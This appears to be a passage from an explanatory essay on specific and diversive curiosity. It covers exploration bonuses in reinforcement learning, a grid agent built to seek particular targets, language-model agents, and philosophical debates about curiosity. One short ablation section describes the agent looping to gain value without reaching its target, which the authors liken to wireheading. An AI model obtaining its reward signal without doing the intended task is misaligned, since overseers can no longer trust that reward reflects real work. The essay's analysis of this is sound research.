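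A count-based agent should fail this test. Looking at an X-ray doesn't change how often the agent has seen the open box, so it would still get the full bonus for opening it. An agent with a prediction-error bonus may pass if its forward model can use the X-ray to predict what the open box will look like. If this reduces its error on opening the box from 1 to 0.2, the agent will have much less reason to open it once its value estimate reflects the smaller bonus. With random network distillation, the X-ray would help only if it looked enough like the open box, because its predictor never learns what one image implies about another.

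Passing would not show that the agent wanted to answer a particular question. The agent can earn more by not looking at the X-ray, for the same reason that it can earn more by walking past a sign that describes the next room. The experimenter can check this by letting the subject decide whether to look. Someone who wants to know what is rattling should welcome a quicker way to find out, whereas the agent may avoid it.

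### Repeat exposure

In this test, subjects repeatedly shake a rattling box without opening it, and the experimenter tells some of them early on what is inside. Specific curiosity should last through the repetitions until subjects learn the contents, while diversive curiosity should fade as the rattle becomes familiar, whether or not they are told.

How long a subject looks at a closed box could be a misleading measure of curiosity about what is inside. Modirshanechi and colleagues say in their 2023 review that the automatic response of turning towards something new weakens after a few exposures. So a person may stop glancing at the box while still wanting to know what is in it. It would be better to offer the subject a chance to open the box from time to time and see whether they take it. Even then, a subject may give up because the answer seems out of reach.

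Wiggin and colleagues found that people were more curious if they had seen only the blurred version of a picture, which fits specific curiosity. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how long people stay interested in a place that offers plenty of novelty but no reward. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, they analysed the choices of 57 people who moved among 61 images by clicking on one of three discs below each image. Three of the images were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and each person had to reach any goal five times.

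Only one goal was reachable in practice, because the chance of reaching either of the others was about one in a hundred million. The reachable goal was worth 2 francs for 21 people, 3 francs for 19 and 4 francs for 17. Participants knew that there were three goals and what each was worth, but not that only one was reachable.

On the way to the goal, one disc led into a region of 50 images with no rewards. One disc there always led back out, and the other two led to another of its images at random. Agents with different bonuses would behave differently in this region. An agent rewarded for information gain eventually loses interest because it learns that the moves are random. An agent rewarded for surprise keeps returning, as it would to a noisy television. An agent rewarded for novelty also stays interested for a long time, because after 100 moves in the region it will have seen each image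 only about twice.

People who had found the 2-franc goal searched for longer and spent more of their time in the random region than people who had found a better one. The 2-franc group's searches were no shorter in the fifth round than in the second. The statistical support for this is modest, as the data were 3.7 times as likely with no trend as with one. Some people who had found the 4-franc goal also kept visiting the random region, although they could not earn more money by doing so.

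Poor knowledge of the layout doesn't easily explain this. Afterwards, participants drew the connections between some of the images, and 30 of the 57 correctly drew the whole path from the dead ends to the last image before the goal. They were given only one image from the random region. About 28% connected it to the region's entrance, and half of those people had never made that move.

Modirshanechi and colleagues then compared four reinforcement-learning models that were identical except that one had a bonus for novelty, one for information gain, one for surprise, and one had no bonus. They fitted each model to two-thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. The novelty model best explained most people's behaviour, and the information-gain model came second. The novelty model predicted more than 40% of clicks in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33%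 for guessing. It also came closest to reproducing 43 summary statistics of people's behaviour.

This is good evidence that people in such a task choose what they have rarely seen, but it doesn't show that they were diversively curious. The people who had found the 2-franc goal had a particular aim, to find a better one. Someone looking for lost keys tries the rooms they haven't searched yet, so a model with a novelty bonus might predict their route very well. Continued exploration by people who had found the 4-franc goal is better evidence of an attraction to novelty for its own sake, but there were only 17 people in that group and not all of them kept exploring. Modirshanechi and colleagues also describe their models, which have about 30 parameters, as summaries of the data rather than confirmed accounts of how people think.

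In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and Mars let people choose freely among environments with learnable sequences. People were more likely to stay where they were learning more, and both expected learning progress and novelty influenced where they went next. An earlier study, *Novelty is not surprise*, found that novelty best explained people's choices when they were searching for a reward, but suggested that a bonus for uncertainty might do better if people had to draw an accurate map.

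Gruaz and colleagues list experiments that variously favour novelty, surprise, information gain, learning progress and *empowerment*, roughly how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. They think these results may differ because the best way to explore depends on the environment. In their simulations, seeking information gain was usually best for finding every place and learning an accurate model, while seeking novelty was usually best for visiting all places equally often. If people also adapt their exploration to the environment, the bonus that best fits their choices may depend more on the task than on their kind of curiosity.

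### Monotony

The monotony test varies what subjects experience before they see the rattling box. Half spend an hour in a bare room and half in a room with plenty going on. Diversive curiosity should make the first group more interested in the box and in any other lively object available. Specific curiosity about the rattle should not depend on the previous hour. Adding a substitute object to the test would therefore be useful, because boredom should increase interest in both objects.

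Berlyne reported that hours of monotony strengthen the search for stimulation in animals and humans. But monotony can also make a new object more surprising, because nothing else has changed, and it leaves the subject with fewer other things to explore. Either effect could make a subject approach the object sooner even if it is not bored.

In *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023) put a small pink rubber ball in an otherwise empty box. Five mice had spent ten minutes in the box before the ball was added, and five others found the ball there from the start. The first group reached their fifth and tenth contacts with the ball significantly sooner. They may have been bored, or they may have been quicker because the other mice had a new box to explore as well as the ball. Kauvar and colleagues were studying how animals respond to change and were not testing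 for boredom.

Plan2Explore, a learning agent that builds a model of its surroundings and plans with it, was tested on a similar task. Its bonus is the disagreement among several predictors about what will happen next, rather than a count or a prediction error. The agent spent 500,000 steps in an empty simulated arena before a magenta ball appeared. It was ten times slower to interact with the ball than an agent that had the ball from the start, which is the opposite of what the mice did.

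The delay came mostly from how the agent trained its model. It picked stored experiences at random, and 10,000 steps after the ball appeared, only about 2% of them came from the changed arena. The model therefore learned about the ball very slowly, even though the agent had often seen it. Kauvar and colleagues' method, Curious Replay, trains the model more often on experiences that it has used least or predicted worst. With Curious Replay, the agent interacted with the ball within 50,000 steps, more than six times faster than before. This was about as fast as when the ball had been there from the start, whereas the mice were faster when the ball was added later.

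Curious Replay did not change the bonus formula, so how quickly an agent responds to a new object after a dull period can depend on how it learns from memory as well as on what it is rewarded for. A cleaner test would first let every subject get used to the box, then give it a dull or varied hour elsewhere before returning it to the box, now with the ball inside. With agents, the experimenter would also need to check that both groups' models learned about the ball equally quickly.

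### Predicted outcomes

The table lists the expected result of each test for agents with the two standard bonuses and for a person who wants to know what is rattling. *Observed* means an experiment has found the result or something close to it. *Derived* means the result follows from the formula or from the definition of specific curiosity.

| Test | Count-based bonus | Prediction-error bonus | Person with a question |
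|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Chooses whatever offers more seldom-seen sights (derived) | Chooses whatever stays harder to predict (derived; partly observed with televisions) | Chooses the source of the answer (observed with blurred pictures) |
| Answer by another route | Still opens the box (derived) | Loses interest if its predictor generalises from the answer to the box, and otherwise still opens it (derived) | Stops searching (derived; two monkeys searched less but did not stop) |
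| Repeat exposure without an answer | Loses interest as visits add up (derived) | Loses interest if the box becomes predictable (derived), but not if it stays random (partly observed with televisions) | Still wants the answer, unless distracted or discouraged (partly observed with blurred pictures) |
| Monotony beforehand | No change (derived) | No change, unless one group has learned more that helps it predict the box (derived) | Little change in the wish to know this answer (derived) |

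## Building an agent that seeks a particular piece of information

A person who wants to know what is rattling in a box is looking for one particular answer, and none of the standard bonuses gives an agent a comparable aim. Ady and colleagues, who listed the five properties of specific curiosity, also built a small agent with three of them. It heads for one target, drops the target on arrival, and learns to return to the place where it gets its targets. They presented the agent earlier in a conference paper, *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning* (2022), and offer it as an illustration, not a recommended final design.

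The agent is modelled on a reader who finishes a novel and goes straight back to the bookshop. She wants to find something to wonder about, as she did the first time, rather than the same book again or its last page.

### How the algorithm works

The agent occupies one square of an 11 by 11 grid. At each step it can stay where it is, move left or right, or move up, either straight or diagonally, but never down. If it moves off the top, it reappears in the middle of the bottom row, on a square that Ady and colleagues call the junction. They left out downward moves so that visit counts for each square would show clearly where the agent had chosen to go. The environment gives no reward.

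The square at the centre of the grid, called the *trigger*, represents the bookshop. Whenever the agent lands on it, the algorithm picks a *target* at random from nine squares in the second row from the top. The target represents the page with the answer.

The algorithm keeps two values for every square. The *lasting value*, $V$, starts at zero and changes slowly over the whole run. The *temporary value*, $V_{\text{temp}}$, is zero unless the agent has a target. Each step then has four parts:

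1. If the agent is on the trigger, the algorithm creates a target and calculates the temporary values.
2. If there is a target, the agent moves to the neighbouring square with the highest temporary value. If there is none, it goes by lasting value, except that one time in five it picks an action at random.
3. The algorithm updates the lasting value of the square that the agent has just left.
4. If the agent has reached the target, the algorithm deletes the target and sets every temporary value back to zero.

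The temporary values come from an imaginary reward of −1 for each move made before the agent reaches the target. The algorithm calculates them by *value iteration*, which repeatedly updates the value of each square from the values of the squares around it. With a discount factor of 0.9, a square one move from the target has a value of −1. Two moves away, the value is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9. Three moves away it is −2.71, and four moves away −3.44. The values rise towards the target, so an agent that always steps to the neighbouring square with the highest value takes the shortest route, even if it has to go round a wall.

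The third part, the update, is the unusual one. The agent learns its lasting values by *temporal-difference learning*, which moves the value of the square it has left, $x$, a small way towards the discounted value of the square it has reached, $x'$:

$$V(x) \leftarrow V(x) + \alpha\,\big[R + \gamma V(x') - V(x)\big]$$

Here $R$ is the environment's reward, which is always zero in this grid, $\gamma$ is the discount factor of 0.9, and $\alpha$, the size of the adjustment, is 0.01. Ady and colleagues subtract the temporary value as well:

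$$V(x) \leftarrow V(x) + \alpha\,\big[R + \gamma V(x') - V(x) - V_{\text{temp}}(x)\big]$$

Because the temporary values are negative, subtracting them raises the lasting value of every square the agent passes through during its search. Ady and colleagues say they chose this rule by intuition, without a strong theoretical reason. They wanted the agent to keep a preference for the places that arouse its curiosity but not for the places that satisfy it.

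The rule has exactly the same effect as a bonus of $-V_{\text{temp}}(x)$ for each step the agent takes while it has a target. The bonus grows with distance from the target, from 1 at one move away to 3.44 at four. If the agent chose its moves by lasting value during the search, it would have a reason never to arrive. The algorithm therefore ignores the lasting values until the agent has reached its target, so the bonus affects only what the agent does between searches.

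### The first cycle

Ady and colleagues start the agent on the trigger and number the steps from 0. All nine possible targets are four rows above the trigger and at most four columns to the side, so every search takes four moves. In the run that they describe, the target was near the top right of the grid, and the agent reached it in step 3. With the published settings, the lasting values change like this:

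| Step | Moves left to the target | Temporary value of the square | Gain in its lasting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 (the trigger) | −3.44 | 0.034 |
| 1 | 3 | −2.71 | 0.027 |
| 2 | 2 | −1.90 | 0.019 |
| 3 | 1 | −1.00 | 0.010 |

The target gains nothing, because the temporary values are back at zero by the time the agent leaves it.

With no target, the agent went back to choosing by lasting value. Most of the squares around it still had a value of zero, so it wandered. By step 7 it had gone off the top of the grid and was back at the junction. It drifted upwards until it happened to reach the square diagonally below the trigger. The trigger was now the most valuable square within reach, so the agent moved onto it in step 16, and the algorithm gave it a new target.

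That last move also raised the value of the square below the trigger by 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.034, or about 0.0003. This increase is tiny, but it is enough to make the agent prefer that square to one valued at zero. The next time the agent passes nearby, it will usually step onto that square and then onto the trigger. Each visit to the trigger can add one more square to the learned path, which grows backwards towards the junction.

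### Larger grids and a missing starting point

Ady and colleagues ran the agent 30 times for 5,000 steps. On average, the trigger had the highest lasting value on the grid by the end, and the values rose steadily from the bottom row up to it. The agent spent much of its time on the path between the junction and the trigger. The value of the possible targets stayed close to zero throughout.

This result supports only one of the three properties, the preference for the trigger, which the agent had to learn and might not have. The algorithm explicitly makes the agent go directly to the target and stop searching when it arrives, and Ady and colleagues say that it is unsurprising to see these two behaviours.

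They then stretched the grid, first to 101 columns and then to 101 rows, and the trigger again had the highest lasting value at the end of every run. In the tall grid, the agent learned the path quickly when the trigger was five rows above the bottom. When the trigger was halfway up, the agent missed it more often and spent longer wandering above it.

In the wide grid, some possible targets gained value too. A target there could be almost 50 columns to one side but only four rows up, so the agent had to travel a long way sideways and sometimes crossed other possible targets. Ady and colleagues are unsure whether this is a fault, since learning to value the steps that have led to answers before may have some benefit.

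The agent failed when they removed the junction from the wide grid. An agent that went off the top now came back at the bottom in about the same column instead of in the middle. In one run it visited the trigger only twice. Its second target was to the left, and after reaching it the agent stayed in that part of the grid, revisiting squares that had gained value during the search.

In principle, those squares lose value when the agent visits them without a target, so it should eventually drift back to the trigger. But if the agent stays on one square, the update removes only a thousandth of the square's value at each step, so the value takes about 700 steps to halve. Ady and colleagues think this would often not matter, because people and animals have something like a junction, such as a home they return to every day. The designer of a machine would have to provide one, or make the agent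 curious so easily that it is never far from a trigger.

The agent's slow learning suggested to Ady and colleagues why people might avoid being made curious. In four experiments by Ruan and colleagues, most participants who were offered the chance to be teased with missing information and then given it declined. This is odd if people enjoy being made curious, as sales of mystery novels suggest. Ady and colleagues propose that people learn this preference separately for each kind of situation, by repeatedly becoming curious in it, and that the experiments were too unfamiliar for anyone to have learned it. Results from a grid with one trigger are a reason to test this hypothesis, but they don't show that it holds for people.

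### Removing one part at a time

Ady and colleagues also removed each part of the algorithm in turn and repeated the first experiment.

| Version | Squares that gained lasting value | Visits to targets |
|---|---|---|
| No directed search | Arbitrary loops, different in each run | 1.2 per run on average |
| Target never deleted | The path to the first target | One arrival, then 4,996 more steps there |
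| Ordinary update | None | 54.2 per run on average |
| No temporary reward | None | Fewer than with the ordinary update |
| Positive temporary reward | Much the same as the full agent | About as many as the full agent |

Without directed search, the agent became curious as usual but chose its moves by lasting value. In nearly half of the runs, it never visited a target. It settled into whatever loop it happened to start on, because its target was still there and each step added value to the loop. The agent thus benefited from leaving its question unanswered. Ady and colleagues compare this to *wireheading*, in which a system obtains its reward signal directly without doing what the signal was meant to encourage.

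When the algorithm never deleted the target, the agent went straight there and stayed for the rest of the run. It had a high value for the trigger but never went back. Ady and colleagues give that value as 0.315, which doesn't fit their published settings. One visit can't add more than 0.1, and by the formula it should add 0.034. That figure also agrees with the 0.0003 they report for the square below the trigger in the first cycle.

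Ady and colleagues warn against likening an agent that stays at its target to a bonus-driven agent dwelling on a novel place, because most bonuses fade with repeated visits and this motivation doesn't. They tried a version in which it faded, but left out the results as uninteresting. They also argue that their grid is the wrong place to compare the two kinds of agent, because an agent gains nothing there from repeated visits and the targets are not at the edge of unexplored territory. That is fair, but it leaves the study without evidence that an agent of this kind learns more, or explores better, than one with a bonus.

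With the ordinary update, the agent still went straight to each target but learned no preference for the trigger, and wandered until it came across the trigger by chance. It reached 54.2 targets per run, more than with any of the other parts missing but far fewer than the full agent.

The last two versions change the negative reward, which Ady and colleagues chose because many psychologists think that curiosity is unpleasant. With no temporary reward, the agent had nothing to follow and moved at random. They then replaced the −1 for each move with a reward of +1 at the target, and changed the sign in the update to match. The agent behaved very similarly, and in a run with the same random choices, its first 1,071 steps were identical. The sign of the values makes little difference as long as they increase towards the target, so the agent's negative reward is no evidence that curiosity has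 to be unpleasant.

### What the designers supplied by hand

The agent knew where every action would take it from every square of the grid. Value iteration needs such a perfect model, but real agents seldom have one. If an agent's model includes a door that isn't there, the temporary values will lead it to a wall. Ady and colleagues suggest that the agent could learn its model from experience, and leave the effects of an imperfect model to future work.

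A model of some kind is harder to do without. In *Specific Machine Curiosity*, the doctoral thesis that includes this work, Ady (2023) argues that a learner must be able to simulate experiences far from where it is, because otherwise it can't intend to go and observe something there. On this view, specific curiosity requires a model or something that does the same job. Many agents that use count-based bonuses have no model.

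The second component supplied by hand was the *curiosity recogniser*, which determines when the agent becomes curious and where the answer is. Ady and colleagues describe it as oracle-like. In the experiments, it made the agent curious at one fixed square and picked a target at random to hold the answer.

This is a much larger simplification, because most of what distinguishes specific curiosity happens in the recogniser. With Chesterton's stain, the recogniser would have to do everything the reader does between noticing the stain and turning the page. Psychologists don't agree on why some unknowns make people curious and others don't, so a programmer has no agreed rule to copy. But once there is a target and a map, finding the way is a problem that route-planning programs routinely solve.

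Ady's thesis gives two questions that a good recogniser should be able to raise about the creaking floorboard in the bookshop: whether it still makes the same noise as last week, and what someone would find underneath if they pried it up. A program could form the first question by marking a stored observation as due for a check. It would have to form the second from what it knows about floors and hidden spaces, because the learner has never observed the space under the board.

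The agent in the grid raises no question of either kind. Nothing at the trigger puzzles it, and it has nothing to find out at the target because its perfect model already includes that square. After 5,000 steps its preferences have changed, but it has learned nothing about the grid.

Of the tests with the rattling box, the agent passes the substitution test, because no other square can draw it away from its target. It fails the test in which the answer comes by another route, because only reaching the chosen square deletes the target. If the answer turned up elsewhere, the agent would keep walking. Ady and colleagues know that a page and a friend can answer the same question, but they simplified by having the agent settle on one source. The agent doesn't represent the question separately from the source, so it can't detect when another source has answered it.

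The agent also cannot give up on a target. Ady and colleagues left out transience, the property that lets a distraction end a person's curiosity. Elsewhere in the paper, they explain that a learner needs transience because some questions have no answer the learner could ever find, such as where the nearest teapot orbiting the Earth is. If their algorithm picked a target the agent could not reach, every square would have a temporary value of −10, so the agent would have no direction to follow. It would stay curious for the rest of the run, adding to the value of any square it stood on.

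### Aiming at a place and aiming at an unknown

The agent's trouble with a second source suggests judging other methods of directed exploration by whether the search ends when the agent reaches a place or when it learns what it was looking for, wherever it is. Ady and colleagues describe this difference in terms of state. Reinforcement learning usually deals with the state of the environment, such as which room the agent is in, whereas a curious learner tries to change the state of its own knowledge.

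Some researchers give agents *options*, which are short-term policies with their own conditions for stopping. An option might take an agent to a doorway and end when it arrives or when it has taken too long. Ady and colleagues think these conditions resemble cessation and transience. But the goal in this example is a place rather than a piece of information, and Colas and colleagues have pointed out that most work on options considers only goals similar to those the agent has already encountered.

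Another approach is to plan towards novel events. Shyam and colleagues, who criticised bonuses as reactive, designed an algorithm in 2019 that does this, called Model-Based Active Exploration. Plan2Explore, the agent that was slow to notice the magenta ball, also plans with a model, and it seeks out situations where its predictors disagree.

An agent that plans can head for something it has never observed, which largely answers the objection that bonuses arrive too late. Disagreement among predictors is also fairly close to a known unknown. If one predictor predicts that a locked door opens on a cupboard and another predicts a staircase, the agent in effect has two candidate answers to one question, and looking behind the door will settle it.

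The planner, however, compares only the sizes of the bonuses it expects, like the agent that left the locked door for the wallpaper. Reading a note that describes the cupboard might make the predictors agree and end the agent's interest in the door, as specific curiosity requires. But a larger disagreement about anything else would draw the agent away before it read the note. The planner aims for a place where it expects a bonus, even though the bonus depends on something it doesn't know.

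*Go-Explore*, a family of algorithms by Ecoffet and colleagues, deals with detachment, the problem of bonuses running out along the way to an unexplored area. It returns the agent directly to a state it has reached before and explores from there. In the maze with two corridors, the agent could return to the middle of the left corridor even though the bonuses on the way had gone. Ady and colleagues call this a useful interim measure. Of these methods, it is the clearest case of aiming at a place, because the agent already knows the chosen state. The agent chooses that state as a good place to start exploring, without considering what in particular lies at the end of the corridor.

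The thesis answers the possible defence of these methods that curiosity is reactive too, since a person becomes curious in reaction to a blurb or a noise. Ady replies that this reaction is directed at a future observation. A bonus makes the agent go back to what it found novel, while a learner with a question seeks an observation it has yet to make, which will be new because it doesn't know the answer. This distinguishes curiosity well from a bonus attached to past visits, but less well from a planner, which also considers the future.

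Colas and colleagues came closer to the recogniser in 2020 with IMAGINE, short for Intrinsic Motivations And Goal INvention for Exploration. The agent makes up goals by combining familiar words in new ways. For example, an agent that has learned what "open the red door" and "lift the blue box" mean could put together "open the blue box" without having seen anyone do it. Ady and colleagues regard this as a possible step towards known unknowns, which learners also build by combining familiar ideas.

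IMAGINE is only a step toward an agent that seeks a particular piece of information, because achieving a goal is different from answering a question. The goal "Open the blue box" fully describes the result, so the agent can check whether it has succeeded, but the question "What is in the blue box?" leaves out the answer. An agent that opened the box without looking inside would achieve the goal but not answer the question, and one that learned the contents from a label would answer the question without opening the box. Still, unlike the agent in the grid, IMAGINE has an aim made of meaningful parts, which can refer to something the agent has never encountered.

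### Giving a language model something to find out

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that today's agents built on large language models don't explore curiously, although they can put questions into words and so might be expected to supply the missing recogniser. The underlying model stays the same while such an agent works. Higher randomness, searches through many lines of reasoning and documents fetched from a database change what the model produces, but they don't improve its predictions about the environment. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether a model might do some of this learning within its context, the text it is currently working from.

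They call such an agent curious if it meets four conditions. It has to predict how its environment will respond to its actions, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions by how much they are likely to improve the predictions, and keep the improvement after the original observations have left its context. They call this form of curiosity task-driven, and call it open-ended if the agent also chooses for itself what to investigate. They consider the conditions open problems for language-model agents, and observe that developers have focused more on finding answers than on coming up with good questions.

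Their example is an agent that studies a new material. It holds several hypotheses, predicts the result of each possible experiment under each hypothesis, and runs the most informative experiment. If the agent knows that an alloy contains either nickel or cobalt and thinks both equally likely, it has 1 bit of uncertainty. A test that gives the same result for both metals removes none of it. A test that comes out positive 90% of the time for nickel and 10% of the time for cobalt removes about 0.53 bits on average, and a test that always tells them apart removes the whole bit. Once the agent knows which metal it is, further tests of this kind give it no new information.

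An agent that worked like this would behave much as specific curiosity requires. It would stop if it read the answer on the supplier's label, but not if it learned a fascinating fact about copper. It would calculate information gain, but only for a single question. Without that restriction, the agent would collect information wherever it was most plentiful and might leave the alloy for something else. The four conditions don't include the restriction, so an agent could meet them all and still wander from subject to subject.

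In the example, a person chose the subject. This need not disqualify the agent, since people become curious about the answers to trivia questions that experimenters give them, even questions they would never have thought of. The trouble with the agent in the grid is that it received only a location, not a question.

The *WorldLLM* system combines statistical inference with curiosity-driven exploration to generate and test hypotheses about its world. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026), which describes WorldLLM in passing, presents a simpler design for an agent that operates mobile apps. When the agent is uncertain in an unfamiliar app, it looks for outside information and assembles what the paper calls an AppCard to reduce its future uncertainty.

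This agent's own uncertainty starts a search, whereas Ady and colleagues had to supply that signal by hand. But the uncertainty is about an unfamiliar app. A person who opens the same app may want to know where the notification setting is, and will stop looking when she finds it. Uncertainty can prompt the agent to look something up, but it doesn't by itself specify what the agent is missing.

A language model could write the specific question out in words, which makes a recogniser look more feasible than it did in 2022. But a model can write "Where is the notification setting?" even when it already knows the answer from training, or when nothing it does depends on knowing. Amayuelas and colleagues raise a version of the first problem when they ask designers to separate what an agent knew beforehand from what it has learned by acting. The office worker and the bricks in the building opposite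 illustrate the second. A working recogniser would have to detect that the answer is missing and select, from all the questions the model could write, the few worth pursuing.

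## Deciding whether diversive curiosity is curiosity

A bored person looking for something to do often has no identifiable question in mind. Several psychologists and philosophers conclude that such a person isn't curious. Others reply that the person has a very broad question, or that curiosity doesn't require a question.

The dispute is harder to settle because "diversive curiosity" can mean either the restless boredom Day described or, in later questionnaires, a broad desire to learn. The arguments against counting it as curiosity are much stronger when the term is used in Day's sense.

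### The authors who exclude it

Berlyne thought that curiosity was not the motive for diversive exploration, because the animal doesn't start with partial information about what it will find. In specific exploration, it already has some information about something, such as an outline it can't make out. But a man who switches on the television because the evening is dull knows nothing yet about the snooker match he will end up watching, so there is nothing about the match that he could already want to find out.

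Berlyne wrote that the distinction seemed important at that stage of the research but was not absolute. Specific exploration seemed to him close to science, philosophy and mathematics, and diversive exploration close to the arts and entertainment. But scientists also care about pleasing structures, and a theatre audience wonders what will happen next. One activity can serve both motives without the motives being the same.

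Berlyne also found that people tended to rate the patterns that attracted more specific exploration as interesting, and those that attracted more diversive exploration as pleasing. This is some evidence that people respond to patterns in two ways, but not that only one of the responses is curiosity.

McNary agrees with Berlyne and also wants to exclude sensation seeking from curiosity. The psychologist Zuckerman, who studied sensation seeking for decades, gave drunk drivers as an example because they accept physical, legal, social and financial risks. Zuckerman and Berlyne both thought that people seek a level of arousal that suits them. McNary argues that this shared explanation doesn't make sensation seeking a form of curiosity, since an optimal level of arousal can also explain persistence and anxiety.

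That answer is sound, but other parts of McNary's case are weaker. She argues that no empirical work has supported treating diversive exploration as curiosity, and cites Day's failure to establish that his questionnaire was reliable. But an unreliable questionnaire measures any motive poorly, so this failure is weak evidence either way. McNary also writes that all the kinds of exploration she reviews, including thrill-seeking, share a root in seeking some type of information. Someone could use that premise to argue that diversive curiosity is curiosity.

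In 1994 Loewenstein questioned whether diversive curiosity should be called curiosity, and he and Markey did so again in 2014. Loewenstein's own theory doesn't cover curiosity without an object. As McNary summarises it, curiosity about a gap in one's knowledge grows as the gap narrows and fades once one has enough information. Each clue in a detective novel narrows such a gap for the reader, but someone flicking through television channels has no particular gap to narrow. However, Loewenstein offered the theory as an account of epistemic curiosity, the desire for knowledge, so it was bound to leave out a desire for amusement. This omission shows that the two desires differ, but someone could accept that and still call both of them curiosity.

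Inan's account of curiosity in *The Philosophy of Curiosity* (2012) centers on the known unknown, and Šuster (2016), in *Curiosity about Curiosity*, sets out its two central claims. First, behind every question asked out of curiosity is a description that picks out a single object unknown to the asker. Second, the curiosity ends when the asker comes to know an object as the one that fits the description. For example, someone who asks whose dog barks at night can form the description "the owner of the dog that barks at night", and learning that the owner is the woman at number 12 satisfies their curiosity.

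A bored man can also form such a description, for example "the programme I will end up watching tonight". But if a friend told him that it would be the snooker, he would know what the description referred to and still be bored, because he wanted to be watching something.

Phillips (2015), in *Curiosity*, a review of five books on the subject, reports that Inan calls novelty seeking, sensation seeking and exploratory behaviour "instinctive" or "behavioural" curiosity. Inan distinguishes these from "conceptual" curiosity, a mental state that requires certain cognitive and linguistic abilities. Šuster adds that Inan's model mainly covers the search for knowledge about objects and leaves out some other kinds of curiosity. So a state that doesn't fit the model may still be curiosity.

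### What the bored person lacks

The case against Day's diversive curiosity rests on three absences: an unknown, an answer, and a preference for one source over another.

The argument from the missing unknown is that curiosity is always about something, and a bored person isn't curious about anything until the search turns something up. The educational psychologist Pekrun replies that an information gap can be broader than a single missing fact. A sailor who has had no news for a month is missing a whole month of events, and almost any newspaper would help to fill that gap. She wants to know what has happened, although she couldn't name one event that she wants to know about.

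The reply works for the sailor because she lacks information, but the man with the dull evening may lack only excitement, and a film he has already seen twice might satisfy him. Anyone who describes him as having a very wide gap in his knowledge would have to explain why a film that fills none of that gap would satisfy him.

The argument from the missing answer is that nothing a bored person could learn would end the search. An answer can satisfy someone who wanted it even in a dull form, such as a line in an index, but nobody relieves boredom by reading a one-line summary of an exciting film. This seems the best argument against Day's sense, because it concerns what the person wants and doesn't depend on how broad the want is.

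The argument that diversive curiosity is not curiosity because anything lively would satisfy it is weak on its own. Someone can want one kind of thing without preferring any particular example of it. A very hungry person who will eat bread, rice or soup still wants food. Similarly, a woman who would be glad to learn about moss, bridges or the Ottoman navy may have a general desire for knowledge, and it is natural to call her curious.

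It therefore matters whether the person would accept substitutes that teach nothing. If a familiar song would please the woman as much as a lecture on bridges, she wants stimulation; otherwise, she wants to learn something but has not decided what. Listening to the song fits Berlyne's description of diversive exploration, provided the song is lively or varied enough, but it would not satisfy the appetite for learning that the questionnaires measure. Authors who disagree about whether diversive curiosity is curiosity may therefore have different people in mind.

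### Curiosity as an attitude towards a question

Philosophers have reached a similar exclusion for different reasons. In English, people are curious *who* won a game or *why* dogs bark. On the question-directed account, curiosity is a desire-like attitude whose content is a question. *Curious to Know* (Haziza, 2022) compares several versions of this account. Whitcomb (2010) treats curiosity as a desire that only knowledge can satisfy. Friedman (2013) and Carruthers (2018) hold that it is a distinct kind of attitude, not a desire, and that it takes questions as its content in the way that belief takes statements.

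Haziza defends the older view that curiosity is a desire to know, but refines it to deal with three difficulties. A person who needs medicine may want to know whether the pharmacy is open without being curious about it, so the desire must be for knowledge for its own sake. People can want to keep knowledge they already have, so it must be a desire to *come to* know. And you might be very curious about what is in a box but refuse to look because opening it would kill you. Haziza takes this to show that other desires can outweigh curiosity, as a wish to avoid calories can outweigh a wish for chocolate.

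Friedman and Carruthers deny that curiosity is a desire to know, because such a desire is about one's own mind. Many animals seem curious but may be unable to think about their own knowledge. Carruthers's example is an animal that comes across something unusual, approaches it, sniffs it and walks round to see the other side. Haziza replies that people also describe a cat as wanting to look out of the window, which is a desire about its own seeing. Both sides accept that curious animals can detect their own ignorance and respond to it, and Haziza thinks this is enough for a desire to know.

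This disagreement matters less for diversive curiosity than for animal curiosity in general. On either view, a curious creature has a question. In Carruthers's example, the animal's question comes from something unusual in front of it. A monkey pacing an empty cage has met nothing unusual, so the example doesn't show that the monkey has a question.

On all these accounts, a person without a question isn't curious. For Whitcomb, Friedman, Carruthers and Haziza, this follows from how they define curiosity, whereas some earlier authors judged diversive exploration directly.

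| Author | What curiosity requires | Grounds for excluding the diversive kind |
|---|---|---|
| Berlyne | Unease at missing information | His own statement about its motives |
| McNary | The same, following Berlyne | Her own statement, which also covers sensation seeking |
| Loewenstein | A gap that the person has noticed | His doubts about the label, and a theory that gives it no gap |
| Inan | For conceptual curiosity, a description of something unknown | None for the name: he sets novelty seeking apart as "instinctive" curiosity |
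| Whitcomb | A desire whose content is a question | Follows if the bored person has no question |
| Friedman and Carruthers | A separate kind of attitude whose content is a question | Follows if the bored person has no question |
| Haziza | A desire to come to know the answer for its own sake | Follows if the bored person has no question, or wants the answer only to pass the time |

The last row matters because bored people do take up questions. *Wondering and Epistemic Desires*, a paper on the difference between wondering and wanting to know, discusses the philosopher Drucker's example of someone who has mislaid their phone and passes the time by thinking about where the word "power" comes from. The "-er" ending suggests a Germanic origin, but then they remember the French *pouvoir*. Drucker judges that this person is wondering about the word without being curious about it, because "it could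 have been anything".

If Drucker is right, having a question isn't enough for curiosity. Haziza's definition explains why. A man whose boss sends him to count the stairs in a building wants to know the number, but only because of his job. Similarly, the person without a phone wants something to think about, and the word gives them that.

*Wondering and Epistemic Desires* defends a weaker connection between wondering and knowledge. Even the idle wonderer compares word endings and weighs the evidence, and so seems to want at least a better understanding of the question. The bored person then has some desire to learn, but only once a question has come up. Haziza also allows that a desire can be curiosity even if it is both for its own sake and for a further end. Someone who starts thinking about "power" to kill time may really want to know after a minute. They have then become curious about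 one particular thing, as the woman in the bookshop did when she read the blurb.

### A very general question

Defenders of diversive curiosity can reply that the bored person already has a very general question, "What is there?" Haziza gives this reply some support in discussing people who are curious to read from a book. They may have no detailed question but still want to know what is in the book, what kind of writing it contains or what it is like to read.

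The man at the television may have a question even though he doesn't know what he will find. According to *Wondering and Epistemic Desires*, Friedman argued that people can wonder about a question when they know too little to think of any possible answer. The reader of Chesterton's story also had a question without knowing that soup was involved.

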